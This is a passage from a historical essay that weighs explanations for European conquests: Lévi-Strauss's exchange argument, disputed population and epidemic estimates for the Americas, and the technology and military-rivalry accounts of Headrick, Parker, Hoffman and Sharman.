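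Lévi-Strauss compared cultures in contact to gamblers who pool their bets, which helps only if they bet on different numbers. He therefore thought that the best partners were cultures that differed from one another and stayed in contact. He described Renaissance Europe as a place where Greek, Roman, Germanic, Arab and Chinese influences had combined. The peoples of the Americas also traded and borrowed from one another. They had domesticated maize and potatoes, and the Maya used a zero. But people had settled the Americas much later than the Old World, so in his view their cultures had had less time to grow apart and had less to teach one another. He thought this made their civilisations less varied and less flexible, which probably explained why they collapsed before a handful of conquerors.

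Lévi-Strauss also argued from dates, as Boas had. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, among peoples whom the theorists had assigned to different races. The industrial revolution began in Europe and soon reached Japan. Lévi-Strauss was sure that it would have started somewhere else if it had not started in Europe, and he thought a lead of some centuries was no more a sign of racial talent than a lead in farming.

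The French writer Roger Caillois attacked the book in 1954 and 1955, accusing Lévi-Strauss of belittling the West while relying on a Western achievement, the systematic study of other cultures. Lévi-Strauss replied angrily, but their quarrel was about the value of civilisations and did not address the roulette argument. That argument's appeal to exchange does not explain why European ships reached China in force instead of Chinese ships reaching Europe. China had exchanged goods and ideas with its neighbours for as long as Europe had, and for centuries it was ahead in printing, gunpowder and iron. Lévi-Strauss's account also gives little weight to epidemics. He accepted that the conquerors were only a handful, without asking how many defenders were already dying or how many local soldiers were fighting on the Spanish side.

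## Epidemics and population loss as an explanation, from 1948

Boas had blamed new diseases for the ruin of many American societies but gave no figures, and Lévi-Strauss said little about epidemics. In 1948 the physiologist Sherburne Cook and the historian Lesley Byrd Simpson, both at the University of California, estimated that the population of central Mexico fell from about 11 million in 1519 to about 2.5 million in 1597. Cook and the historian Woodrow Borah later more than doubled the estimate for 1519.

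Epidemics are evidence against the second step of the inference from conquest, the claim that the decisive advantage was mental. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people died and when, because deaths in the 1570s cannot explain a defeat in 1521.

### From tribute to people

No census of Mexico survives from before the Spaniards arrived, so Cook and Borah worked mainly from tax records. Borah explains in *Renaissance Europe and the Population of America* that they had Spanish counts for about nine-tenths of some 2,000 towns in the 1560s, half around 1550, and a tenth in the early 1530s. For the years before the conquest, they had the Aztec tribute rolls, which list in pictures the goods each province owed the empire.

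The linguist Ángel Rosenblat (1967), in *La población de América en 1492*, set out how they got from those rolls to a population for 1519:

1. They converted the tribute, which included clothing, maize, feathers and gold, into two units: cotton mantles and fanegas of grain. A fanega was about 55 litres.
2. They assumed that each taxpaying household owed one mantle or two fanegas a year, so a province that sent 10,000 mantles had 10,000 such households. This gave them 1,129,071 households in the empire.
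3. They multiplied by 4.5 people per household, which made about 5.08 million people.
4. They added everyone they thought the rolls left out: nobles, priests, craftsmen, serfs on nobles' land, slaves, and the peoples outside the empire. This brought the total to 25.2 million.

Only about a fifth of the final figure therefore comes from the tribute. Borah gives these totals for the Indigenous population of central Mexico:

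| Year | Millions |
|---|---|
| 1518 | 25.2 |
| 1532 | 16.8 |
| 1548 | 6.3 |
| 1568 | 2.65 |
| 1585 | 1.9 |
| 1595 | 1.375 |
| 1605 | 1.075 |

By these figures, the population fell by 96 per cent in less than a century. The hot coasts lost the most. Cook and Borah calculated that the coastal population was 48 times larger in 1518 than in 1568, and the high plateau's population between six and seven times larger.

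### How far the totals can be trusted

Rosenblat put the population in 1519 at about 4 million. He objected that the Aztecs had imposed tribute on defeated provinces as a whole, and that nothing showed they had charged a fixed amount per family. Cook and Borah had chosen one mantle or two fanegas for each family after reading a few Spanish and Indigenous statements that disagreed widely, most of them written decades after the conquest.

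Rosenblat also checked their calculation for 1548, which they had used for the proportion of untaxed people in 1519. For the province of Tlaxcala, they multiplied 100,000 taxpayers by 2.8 to get 280,000 people. They added half as many again for exempt commoners and nobles, and then half of the new total for serfs, which made 630,000. But around 1562 the viceroy had written in the margin of a report that Tlaxcala had slightly fewer than 50,000 taxpayers, including more than 11,000 nobles. With the same multiplier, his figure gives at most 140,000 people. Rosenblat found similar double counting elsewhere. At Culhuacán, near Mexico City, an inspector had already included 170 serfs in his count of people who paid tribute, so there was no reason to add them again.

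Later critics have focused on how large the error could be. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró (2023), in *Epidemias, población y tributo en Nueva España en el siglo XVI*, point out that by Cook and Borah's own calculations one town paid 31 times as much per head as another around 1548, so tribute is a poor guide to population. They endorse a 1980 calculation by Rudolph Zambardino, who carried the uncertainty in each assumption through to the final estimate. He found that the evidence for 1519 fitted any population from 2.2 million to 28 million.

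In *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998), the historian David Henige argued that the high population estimates for the Americas rested on scanty and often mistaken data, and that extrapolating from such data was a matter of opinion, however much arithmetic it involved. In his view, nobody could show that any one figure above a certain minimum was more likely than another.

His criticism applies to low figures too. Rosenblat projected backwards from a royal geographer's compilation of about 1570, although the geographer wrote that many once-populous provinces were almost empty. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, found that Rosenblat was the only leading authority to put the century's decline below 25 per cent. The others differed enormously over the starting population but agreed that it collapsed, and McCaa thought that central Mexico had lost more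 than half its people and probably more than three-quarters. Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró reject the totals for 1519 and 1532 but find those from 1568 onwards tolerable, and these later totals alone imply that the population fell by nearly half between 1568 and 1595.

Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 have ranged from Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million to more than 100 million. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that there were about 60 million people, of whom about 90 per cent had died by 1600. They argued that forest grew back over the abandoned fields and took up enough carbon dioxide to help cool the planet. In 2024 Amy King and colleagues reported from a newer Antarctic ice core that carbon dioxide had fallen gradually from 1516 to 1670,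 without the sudden drop that earlier cores had suggested. They thought this was still consistent with a large change in land use in the Americas.

Combining 119 estimates does not remove an error that many of them share. Low figures also spread from one source to another. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) traces many of the early population figures in Angus Maddison's widely used economic data to a 1978 atlas. The atlas's compilers chose Rosenblat's figure of 5 million for Mexico largely because 30 million seemed improbable.

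A high estimate of the population before the conquest does not automatically weaken the racial explanation. Rosenblat remarked that if Cortés had invaded a country of 25 million with 500 men, his victory would look superhuman. The larger the population, the more the epidemic explanation depends on how many people were already sick or dead by the time of the fighting.

### Why a new disease killed so many

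Borah inferred the cause of the losses by comparing regions. Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where Spain first settled, had only one to five thousand Spaniards in the decade when he believed millions died, too few to have killed so many directly. After European ships arrived, populations fell comparably on isolated Pacific islands but not in India and China, which had long exchanged diseases with the rest of the Old World. Members of James Cook's expedition guessed that Hawaii had about 400,000 people in 1778. The 1853 census counted 71,019, though no foreign army had conquered the islands.

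A virgin-soil epidemic is an outbreak in a population with no recent exposure to the disease, so nearly everyone is susceptible at once. People who survive smallpox are normally immune for life. In Spain the disease returned so often that most adults had already had it and it chiefly infected children, whereas in Mexico in 1520 it infected every age group. McCaa reasons that if children made up a third of the population, this difference alone would have tripled the death rate, even if the virus was no more dangerous to each person who caught it.

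It also left nobody to look after the sick. A smallpox patient may be unable to fetch water or food for weeks, and the Franciscan friar Motolinía wrote that whole households died because everyone in them fell ill together. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 died, or 6 per cent. In a settlement about half that size, where people refused nursing, 163 died, or 74 per cent. People chose whether to accept nursing, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that nursing probably explains much of it.

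McCaa found no proof for the common belief that Native Americans had inherited a weaker immunity to smallpox. He gave more weight to a proposal by the epidemiologist Francis Black, who argued that a virus adapts to the immune system of the person it infects and is then more dangerous to someone with similar immune genes. Native American populations vary less in those genes than European or African populations do, so a virus might become deadlier as it passes through a family. The group's lack of variety would then be dangerous even if no one's immune system were defective.

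### Smallpox and the siege of Tenochtitlan

Smallpox reached Mexico with Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. McCaa reconstructs the sequence from Spanish letters and from annals in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. The last two entries below are the usual dates for the siege.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–May 1520 | Narváez lands near Veracruz and smallpox breaks out on the coast |
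| 30 June 1520 | The Aztecs drive Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses |
| September–October 1520 | Smallpox reaches the city, where it lasts about sixty days |
| Late November or early December 1520 | The new ruler, Cuitlahuac, dies of it after a reign of eighty days |
| January 1521 | Cortés is back in the Valley of Mexico |
| May 1521 | The siege begins |
| 13 August 1521 | The city surrenders |

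The Aztecs therefore defeated Cortés before the epidemic reached them. This counts against explaining the conquest by Spanish intelligence, since he lost to the same enemy little more than a year before he won.

The epidemic weakened the Aztecs' leadership as well as reducing their numbers. A new ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by campaigning against them, but Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time for this, and Cortés won over or defeated the towns one at a time. Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés, recalled that the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed partly because many of its warriors were still too weak to fight. Another conquistador, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, testified that the disease had killed more than a quarter of the Indians, including many captains whom the Spaniards would otherwise have had to face. He was asking the crown for a reward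 at the time, so he had little to gain by attributing Spanish success to disease.

But smallpox also struck the Spaniards' allies. It killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had persuaded his people to stand by Cortés after the defeat in June. The Spaniards benefited because most of them were already immune. Cortés also reported that towns whose lords had died asked him to approve the successors, which gave him political influence over both allies and former enemies. But the epidemic alone cannot explain why one group of infected cities defeated another.

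Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the smallpox outbreak of 1520 had been mild and that later writers had copied an exaggeration from the friar Motolinía. McCaa replied that Brooks had relied on a corrupt version of Motolinía's work. In the better manuscript, Motolinía wrote that half the people died in some provinces and somewhat fewer in others. An abridger had changed this to more than half in most provinces. Smallpox also appears as a main event of 1520 in several Nahuatl annals independent of Motolinía. McCaa concluded that between a tenth and a half of the population had died, perhaps about midway between the two.

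The epidemics of 1545 and 1576 probably killed a larger share of the population than the one in 1520. By then the Spaniards had ruled for decades, so most of the century's losses help to explain why Mexico remained a colony but not why Tenochtitlan fell.

The evidence for Peru is weaker. Many historians believe that smallpox killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in the 1520s and that his death led to the war between his sons, which was ending when Pizarro arrived. The early accounts disagree about what he died of, and some specialists doubt that it was smallpox. In *The Historical Demography of Latin America*, Borah accepted that an Old World epidemic had reached Peru before Pizarro, and warned that even the last Inca population counts were taken after the epidemic had devastated the empire.

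### Crosby, McNeill and the weeds

Two American historians turned these regional findings into a general account of European expansion. Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* (1972) describes how people, plants, animals and germs crossed the Atlantic after 1492. Smallpox, horses, cattle and wheat went west, while maize, potatoes and manioc went east and fed growing populations in Europe, Africa and China. Crosby considered these biological changes the most important result of Columbus's voyages, and he treated smallpox as a major factor in the conquests of Mexico and Peru.

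*Ecological Imperialism* (1986) argued that people of European descent came to dominate temperate lands as far apart as North America, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand because the settlers brought species that helped one another. Their germs killed the inhabitants, their livestock multiplied on the emptied land, and their weeds covered the ground the animals had trampled. Smallpox broke out around Sydney in April 1789, fifteen months after the first British settlers landed. How it got there is still disputed, but the governor thought it had killed half the Aboriginal people of the district.

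Wallace had compared the spread of Europeans to that of European weeds, which he thought succeeded because they were more vigorous. Crosby explained the weeds' success more specifically by their long history alongside farming. Weeds grow quickly on disturbed soil, and those of the Old World had spent thousands of years among ploughs and grazing herds. Many native plants of the Argentine pampas had no such history, and when cattle and horses ate them down to the roots, clover, thistles and other European plants took over. Riding through Uruguay in 1833, Darwin saw one species of European thistle covering an area he guessed at several hundred square miles. European weeds made less headway on the Great Plains, where bison had long grazed the native grasses. The invading plants were suited to particular conditions that settlers created, and were not superior everywhere.

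William McNeill, a historian at the University of Chicago, published *Plagues and Peoples* in 1976. He had wondered how Cortés, with fewer than 600 men, could overthrow an empire of millions, and why so many Mexicans then gave up their religion. McNeill argued that dense populations keep certain diseases in constant circulation. Measles, for example, dies out unless several hundred thousand people live in close enough contact for births to supply it with new victims. In such populations these infections become childhood diseases, and adults who survive them can carry them to peoples with no previous exposure. He thought the plague also demoralised the Mexicans because it killed them and spared the Spaniards, which both sides took as a sign of divine favour.

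McNeill wrote that he got the idea from reading that smallpox was raging in Tenochtitlan on the night the Aztecs expelled Cortés. By McCaa's dates, smallpox reached the city at least two months later. The error does not affect McNeill's general argument about disease and population density, but it wrongly implied that the epidemic enabled Cortés to escape when he was defeated.

Neither writer fully explained why the Old World had so many more epidemic diseases than the Americas, a question Jared Diamond took up in the 1990s.

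### Objections to the virgin-soil account

David Jones, a physician and historian, challenged the virgin-soil account in his article *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003). He complained that historians who wrote that Native Americans had "no immunity" often failed to say whether they meant immunity acquired by surviving a disease or inherited resistance. The distinction matters because a Spaniard who had escaped smallpox as a child also lacked acquired immunity, and a Mexican who survived it in 1520 had as much as any Spaniard. Jones argued that hunger, overwork, displacement and the breakdown of communities raise the death rate from infections in any population, and that European colonisation had caused all of these.

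He also warned that talk of inborn weakness can reproduce racial thinking. Victorian writers had said that Native peoples were bound to die out because their minds were inferior. A historian who blames inferior genes instead still treats their dying out as inevitable and relieves the colonisers of responsibility. Borah came close to this when he wrote that blaming the Spaniards for the epidemics amounted to asking why they had not anticipated Pasteur. Yet he also listed the bloodshed of conquest, the disruption of Indigenous economies and famine among the causes, and noted that officials exposed survivors to further infection by moving them into new towns.

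*Beyond Germs* (2015), edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, extended Jones's argument across North America. Kelton had earlier studied the smallpox epidemic that swept the Southeast from 1696 to 1700. English traders in Virginia and Carolina were buying captives from Native raiders, and this trade spread the virus from the Atlantic coast to the Mississippi valley. Raids also drove people into crowded, fortified villages, where they went hungry and infected one another. Kelton argued that the disease would have spread less widely without the slave trade.

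Hispaniola is good evidence for these critics. According to Rosenblat, a Dominican friar wrote in 1517 that officials had counted 46,000 Indians on the island after his order arrived in 1510 and 16,000 a few years later, and that only about 10,000 were left. The first well-recorded smallpox epidemic there began at the end of 1518. By then, most of the people had died or fled while the Spaniards were forcing them to dig for gold, though unrecorded diseases may have contributed to the decline.

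This criticism changes the explanation of the deaths more than it supports the theory of superior intelligence, because enslaving people, taking their food and driving them from their homes do not require superior intelligence. The criticism does weaken any account that attributes the conquest to disease alone, because settlers needed some power over people before they could force them into mines or missions.

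### What ancient DNA has added

Since the 2010s geneticists have been able to recover traces of pathogens from old teeth and bones. In 2018 Åshild Vågene and colleagues examined skeletons from Teposcolula-Yucundaa, a Mixtec town in southern Mexico with a cemetery from the epidemic of 1545–50. They found *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a fever similar to typhoid, in ten of them, but not in five people buried there before the Spaniards came. Other researchers identified the same bacterium in a Norwegian skeleton from about 1200, so Europeans could have brought it. The method cannot detect viruses that carry RNA instead of DNA, and another infection may have been killing people at the same time. Paratyphi C spreads through contaminated food and water, which fits the critics' emphasis on living conditions.

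Axel Guzmán-Solís and colleagues reported in 2021 that people buried in colonial Mexico City had carried hepatitis B virus and a parvovirus related to strains from Africa. They suggested that the slave trade had brought both across the Atlantic. The Americas also had their own diseases. A 2024 study of ancient bacterial genomes strengthened the case that syphilis and its relatives originated there, and a 2025 study showed that one form of leprosy was present long before Columbus. None of these studies identifies the disease that caused the epidemic of 1520, which historians know from written descriptions of the rash.

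There is some evidence on inherited resistance. In 2016 John Lindo and colleagues compared 25 ancient people from the coast of British Columbia with 25 living members of the Tsimshian, a First Nation in the same region. A variant of one immune gene had been nearly universal before contact and was much rarer afterwards, as expected if it had become a disadvantage against new diseases. The sample is small, and other events in the population's history might have caused part of the change. Even if the result holds, it concerns a gene that helps the body recognise microbes and has no known connection with intelligence.

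### India and tropical Africa

The epidemic explanation fails for India. Traders had linked India to the Middle East and Europe for thousands of years, and Indians already had smallpox, measles and plague. Borah found no fall in population between Vasco da Gama's arrival in 1498 and Clive's victories in the 1750s that he could trace to European contact. The great Bengal famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions, came after the East India Company had taken power there, so it cannot explain the takeover.

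Disease put the British at a disadvantage in India. In the 1830s British soldiers in Bengal died at a rate of about 71 per thousand each year, compared with about 15 in Britain, according to army records that the historian Philip Curtin collected. Indian soldiers in the same service died at a much lower rate, which gave the Company another reason to rely on them. Any explanation of the conquest of India must include the soldiers, money and divided politics that Seeley described.

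Disease put Europeans at a far greater disadvantage in tropical Africa. Portuguese ships reached the Gold Coast in 1471, two decades before Columbus crossed the Atlantic, but for about four centuries Europeans in West Africa seldom held much more than coastal forts and trading posts. African states were strong enough to keep them there, and malaria and yellow fever killed many newcomers. Curtin found that British soldiers in Sierra Leone died at a rate of 483 per thousand each year between 1817 and 1836. Africans who survived malaria in childhood kept a partial immunity, and some had also inherited protection, such as the sickle-cell trait. Ranking races by resistance to disease would therefore have placed Europeans below Africans in West Africa.

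In 1841 the British government sent three steamships up the river Niger. Of about 145 Europeans on board, some 130 caught fever and more than 40 died. In 1854 the naval surgeon William Baikie took another steamer up the river and gave his crew quinine every day to prevent malaria. None of the twelve Europeans died in nearly four months on the river. French chemists had isolated quinine in 1820 from the bark of the Andean cinchona tree, which Europeans had learned to use in Peru.

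European governments controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. Inherited differences in intelligence could not have changed enough between Baikie's voyage and the 1890s to explain this. Quinine, cleaner camps and shorter campaigns had made the interior less deadly, though Curtin cautioned against giving quinine too much credit. When France conquered Madagascar in 1895, it lost about 25 men in combat and nearly 6,000 to disease, mostly malaria, which doctors already knew how to prevent. The French still won, with a few thousand men fit to march on the capital and artillery that the defenders could not match.

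## Ships, guns and military rivalry as an explanation, from 1979

Artillery like the guns France took to Madagascar appears in most histories of empire. But until the late 1970s historians argued chiefly about why Europeans wanted colonies, and assumed that Europeans could seize them. Daniel Headrick, an American historian, objected in a 1979 article, and then in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), that a government needs both a motive for conquest and a means of achieving it at a price it is willing to pay.

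In this explanation, the victors' advantage lay in equipment, training and organisation, which other people can buy, copy or learn. Headrick (2010), in *Imperialism and Technology*, calls a technology superior if it gives its owners more power over nature, for example to travel faster or kill more efficiently. He warns against mistaking this for moral superiority, and people can just as easily mistake it for superior intelligence.

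### Steamers, rifles and cables

Eighteenth-century European warships were strong on the open sea but much less useful on rivers, where the water was often too shallow and the wind or current against them. Steamers removed much of this difficulty. In the First Opium War (1839–42) the East India Company's *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that needed only about six feet of water, towed sailing warships into position and shelled forts and junks near Canton. In 1842 a British fleet that included steamers went up the Yangtze and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government made peace within weeks.

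Firearms changed later in the century. A soldier with a muzzle-loading musket usually stood to ram powder and ball down the barrel, fired two or three times a minute, and could not count on hitting a man more than about 100 yards away. A breech-loading rifle opens at the back, so a soldier could reload it while lying behind cover. He could also fire several times faster and hit targets at several hundred yards. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1884 used the recoil of each shot to load the next and fired about 600 rounds a minute.

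The telegraph let governments use small garrisons more efficiently. In the 1830s, a letter from Britain took five to eight months to reach India by sailing ship. After engineers completed a submarine cable in 1870, a telegram could reach Bombay in about five hours, and London could order troops from one colony to another during a crisis. Together with quinine, these inventions made conquest much cheaper just when European governments were seizing most of Africa.

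### Omdurman

The battle of Omdurman shows how large the difference in weapons had become. On 2 September 1898, about 25,000 men under the British general Herbert Kitchener fought about 50,000 from the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that had controlled most of Sudan since 1885. By the afternoon, some 11,000 Mahdists and 48 of Kitchener's men were dead.

Kitchener had 44 Maxim guns, 20 on land and 24 on river gunboats, and 80 pieces of artillery. At their full rate the Maxims could fire 26,400 bullets a minute, as many as 8,800 men with muzzle-loaders could fire at three shots each. No crew could keep this up for long, but the Mahdists attacked in daylight across more than a mile of open ground, and hardly any of those in the first assault got within 300 yards of the British line. Many of them had rifles, mostly older ones in poor repair, but few got close enough to have much chance of hitting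 anyone.

About two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. In the second half of the battle, a brigade of some 3,000 men repelled two large attacks from different directions. Three of its four battalions were Sudanese, and some of its soldiers had once served the Mahdists. As with Seeley's sepoys, anyone who takes the victory as proof of the winners' superior intelligence must include the Sudanese who fought on the winning side.

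Good weapons did not always bring victory. In November 1883 the Mahdists surrounded and destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British commander, William Hicks, although it had breech-loading rifles and modern German artillery. Hicks's men were badly trained and short of water. Kitchener, by contrast, spent two years preparing, and his engineers built a railway across the Nubian Desert to bring up supplies.

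Headrick treats technology as a necessary but not sufficient cause of the nineteenth-century conquests in Africa and Asia. When he extended his study to six centuries, he found that technology explained some periods poorly. He attributes the conquest of India more to tactics and organisation than to weapons. Britain lost a war in Afghanistan in the early nineteenth century despite having the most advanced industry in the world. After 1945 France, the Soviet Union and the United States each lost to insurgents in a poorer country despite controlling the air, and few people have attributed those defeats to a lack of intelligence.

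### Parker's military revolution

Industrial weapons cannot explain the conquests Europeans made before they had such weapons. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, notes that Europeans already controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had scarcely begun outside Britain. He recalculated this widely repeated figure and got between 36 and 51 per cent, depending on how much of the Americas and Siberia Europeans actually controlled, but he kept the lower figure of 35 per cent. That figure includes former colonies and Europe itself, which makes up 8 per cent of the world's land. By 1914 the share had risen to 84 per cent.

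The British historian Geoffrey Parker gave the best-known explanation for the earlier period in *The Military Revolution* (1988). Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, summarise the changes in European warfare under four headings:

1. After about 1430, heavy bronze cannon could break the high walls of medieval castles, which gave attackers the advantage.
2. About a century later, engineers restored the defenders' advantage by building low, thick fortresses on a geometric plan, with projecting bastions from which gunners could cover every stretch of wall.
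3. In the early sixteenth century, shipbuilders found ways to mount heavy guns on full-rigged sailing ships.
4. After 1590, infantry learned to fire in volleys, with one rank shooting while the others reloaded.

Parker argues that a particular military and naval advantage often made European expansion both possible and profitable. He does not claim that Europeans were generally superior, morally or materially. The advantage varied greatly from place to place. Subrahmanyam and Parker think the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru hardly needed the military revolution, since they fought few sieges and even fewer naval battles, and their opponents had never faced steel weapons or cannon. In Asia, the Europeans' opponents had both, and Pizarro's 168 men and 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal empire. The new kind of fortress was the only European innovation that was useful everywhere, because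 a small garrison could hold it until ships arrived.

In this account, Europeans could not defeat the strongest Asian states on land until much later, after European powers had begun competing with one another overseas and improved their methods further. It does not explain why Europe kept improving its weapons faster than the rest of the world.

### Hoffman's tournament

The usual explanation was competition between states. The historian Paul Kennedy argued that rivalry among Europe's many states had led to an arms race. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at the California Institute of Technology, found this incomplete because Indian states also fought one another constantly in the eighteenth century and adopted new weapons quickly, yet most of the innovations they used came from the West. In a 2012 article and then in his book, he set out to explain why rivalry produces innovation in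 some places and not in others.

Hoffman models war as a tournament, a contest in which the competitors spend heavily for the chance of a prize. Two rulers can fight for a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory. Ruler 1 spends z1 on his forces and ruler 2 spends z2. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending, so ruler 1 wins with probability z1/(z1 + z2).

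Spending has a political cost, because subjects resist taxes and nobles may desert. Each unit costs ruler 1 an amount c1 and ruler 2 an amount c2. A ruler who takes part also pays a fixed cost, b, to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. Ruler 1 can therefore expect to gain

P × z1/(z1 + z2) − c1 × z1 − b.

Each ruler raises his spending until one more unit would add no more to his expected winnings than it costs him. If Z stands for total spending, this happens for ruler 1 when P × z2/Z² = c1, and for ruler 2 when P × z1/Z² = c2. Adding the two equations gives P/Z = c1 + c2, so

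Z = P/(c1 + c2).

Total spending is therefore high when the prize is valuable and both rulers can raise money cheaply. But the ruler with the higher cost, c2, will stay out unless the prize, P, is at least b × (1 + c2/c1)², the amount needed to cover his fixed cost. If he stays out, the other ruler takes the prize unopposed and neither spends money on fighting.

Hoffman then adds learning by doing. Before the nineteenth century, most improvements came from soldiers and gunmakers who tried something in a war and kept whatever worked. In the model, each unit of spending gives a ruler one random draw from a pool of possible improvements, and the best draw becomes the next generation's technology. Rulers who spend more get more draws, but they all draw from the same pool, so no people in the model is better at inventing than another.

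Suppose P is 8, b is 1, and an army's effectiveness starts at 1 and can improve by at most 0.25 in one reign. Assume all improvements up to 0.25 are equally likely, and each reign's discoveries open up a new set of possible improvements of the same size. Hoffman shows that the expected gain per reign is then 0.25 × Z/(Z + 1). The table applies this formula to three regions that differ only in the rulers' costs.

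| Costs of the two rulers | Smallest prize worth a war | Total spending, Z | Expected gain per reign | Effectiveness after ten reigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 4 | 25 | 0, no war | 0 | 1.00 |

Although everyone in the example is equally clever, the low-cost region leads the high-cost one by about 7 per cent after one reign and by a third after ten. Its lead over the peaceful region grows from 20 per cent to 200 per cent over the same period.

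The lead grows only on the assumption that new discoveries keep making others possible. If the stock of possible improvements were fixed, both warring regions would nearly exhaust it within ten reigns and end up almost level. The gunpowder weapons of 1500 were still new and left much room for improvement, whereas mounted archers had been refining their methods for more than 2,000 years.

### Does the history fit the model?

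Europe's rulers fought often and spent heavily on war, as the model requires. Between 1550 and 1600 the main European powers were at war 71 per cent of the time. In the 1780s military spending, including payments on war debts, took about 12 per cent of national income in Britain and 7 per cent in France. Measured against wages, both countries spent more than twice as much per person as China. Hoffman adds that kings enjoyed the glory of victory and suffered little from defeat. Between 1498 and 1789 no major western European monarch lost his throne by losing a foreign war.

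China's emperors usually had no neighbour of comparable size to fight. Their most dangerous enemies were nomadic horsemen, who had no cities to besiege and could ride away from cannon, so for a long time it made sense to spend money on cavalry instead. India had plenty of wars, but Hoffman argues that rulers there found it politically harder to raise revenue. Distance also slowed learning, because an Asian ruler who wanted the latest European methods might have to bring in a whole team of craftsmen from the other side of the world, while a French king could study his neighbours' guns and hire their gunmakers.

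Nobody can observe a ruler's political costs directly, so Hoffman infers them partly from wartime taxes. This is nearly circular, because taxes also reflect the spending that those costs are meant to explain. Tax revolts and the desertion of nobles give him more independent evidence, but revolts are hard to quantify. The model also doesn't show how large Europe's lead was at any particular date.

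Political costs changed too quickly to be explained by inborn social efficiency, as a follower of Kidd could try to do while accepting all the equations. The Dutch Republic had only ten years of peace in the seventeenth century but 51 in the eighteenth, when its governments found it harder to raise taxes for war.

Hoffman traces the costs to political history. Western Europe had no strong state for centuries after Rome fell, and no later ruler united it, whereas China formed a powerful empire early. He thinks that if Charlemagne's descendants had not fought one another and the Mongols had not conquered China, historians might now be asking why China conquered the world. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, takes this to mean that Europe met the conditions for military progress largely by luck.

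### Sharman denies the early lead

J. C. Sharman, who teaches international relations at Cambridge, doubts that Europeans had much of a military lead to explain before the late eighteenth century. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argues that the methods that defined the military revolution in Europe were missing from European expeditions overseas. A king at war in Flanders might command tens of thousands of drilled infantry with a siege train, whereas Cortés and Pizarro led a few hundred adventurers. Trading companies did much of the later fighting overseas.

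In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman attributes early European expansion to three other causes. Disease weakened the peoples of the Americas. Asian empires cared mainly about land and left the sea to others. Where Europeans met a strong state in Asia or Africa, they usually deferred to it and looked for local partners.

In 1686 the English East India Company stopped deferring to the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb and went to war with him, hoping to win better terms of trade. Mughal forces drove the English from their posts in Bengal and besieged Bombay, and in 1690 the Company had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. When the Company won at Plassey in 1757, the Mughal empire had already broken up, and Clive had bribed his opponent's leading general.

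Europeans lost elsewhere too. A Chinese army under Koxinga, a commander loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty, expelled the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662, and in 1698 Omani forces took the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa after a siege of nearly three years. A reviewer of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* in *Times Higher Education* accepts his argument for these centuries but thinks the familiar story about guns and empire is true for 1800 to 1950. The battle of Omdurman, fought in 1898, falls within that later period, so it doesn't contradict Sharman's argument about the earlier centuries.

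The figure of 35 per cent for 1800 is also almost no evidence that Europeans could defeat the large states of Asia before 1750. Most of the land that Europeans held outside Europe was in the Americas and Siberia, where they had fought peoples without guns, and in the Americas many of those peoples were dying of new diseases. Europeans held very little of China, Japan, Persia or the Ottoman empire.

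### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Hoffman and Sharman both have to explain how Portugal, with little more than a million people, came to tax trade in the Indian Ocean. Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498. In February 1509 a Portuguese fleet destroyed a combined force of Egyptian, Gujarati and Calicut ships off Diu, in Gujarat. Afonso de Albuquerque then took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz. Portuguese captains made merchants buy passes and call at Portuguese ports to pay duties, and they seized ships that sailed without a pass.

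Hoffman credits all this to gunpowder technology, by which he means guns, ships, fortresses, discipline and older weapons such as pikes. At Malacca the defenders outnumbered the Portuguese by nearly twenty to one, but the landing party turned back the sultan's war elephants with pikes. Albuquerque immediately built a stone fortress, which in 1568 held out against a force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies.

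Under the model, if both sides had spent in proportion to their numbers, the Portuguese at Malacca would have needed weapons and training about twenty times as effective as the defenders' to have an even chance. A head count exaggerates the gap, because a warship is worth many men with spears. Even so, the attackers' guns could hardly have made up the whole difference, since the defenders had guns too. The Portuguese claimed to have captured some 3,000 of them, though many must have been small.

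The Portuguese also had local help at Malacca and Goa, which fits well with Sharman's emphasis on partners. At Malacca, Chinese merchants who had quarrelled with the sultan lent Albuquerque junks for the landing. At Goa, a Hindu sea captain named Timoja urged him to attack and supplied ships and men.

Hoffman replies that the alliances are themselves evidence that the technology mattered, and he makes the same argument about Mexico. In the final campaign against Tenochtitlan, Cortés had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Indigenous allies. Hoffman argues that the allies joined him because his weapons, including thirteen armed galleys he built for the lake around the city, could open gaps in the Aztec lines that the allies could then exploit with their numbers. He is probably right that people seldom join a side they expect to lose. But the allies may also have wanted a partner from outside their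 own rivalries, or have thought they were using the newcomers. The alliance alone does not show which reason mattered most.

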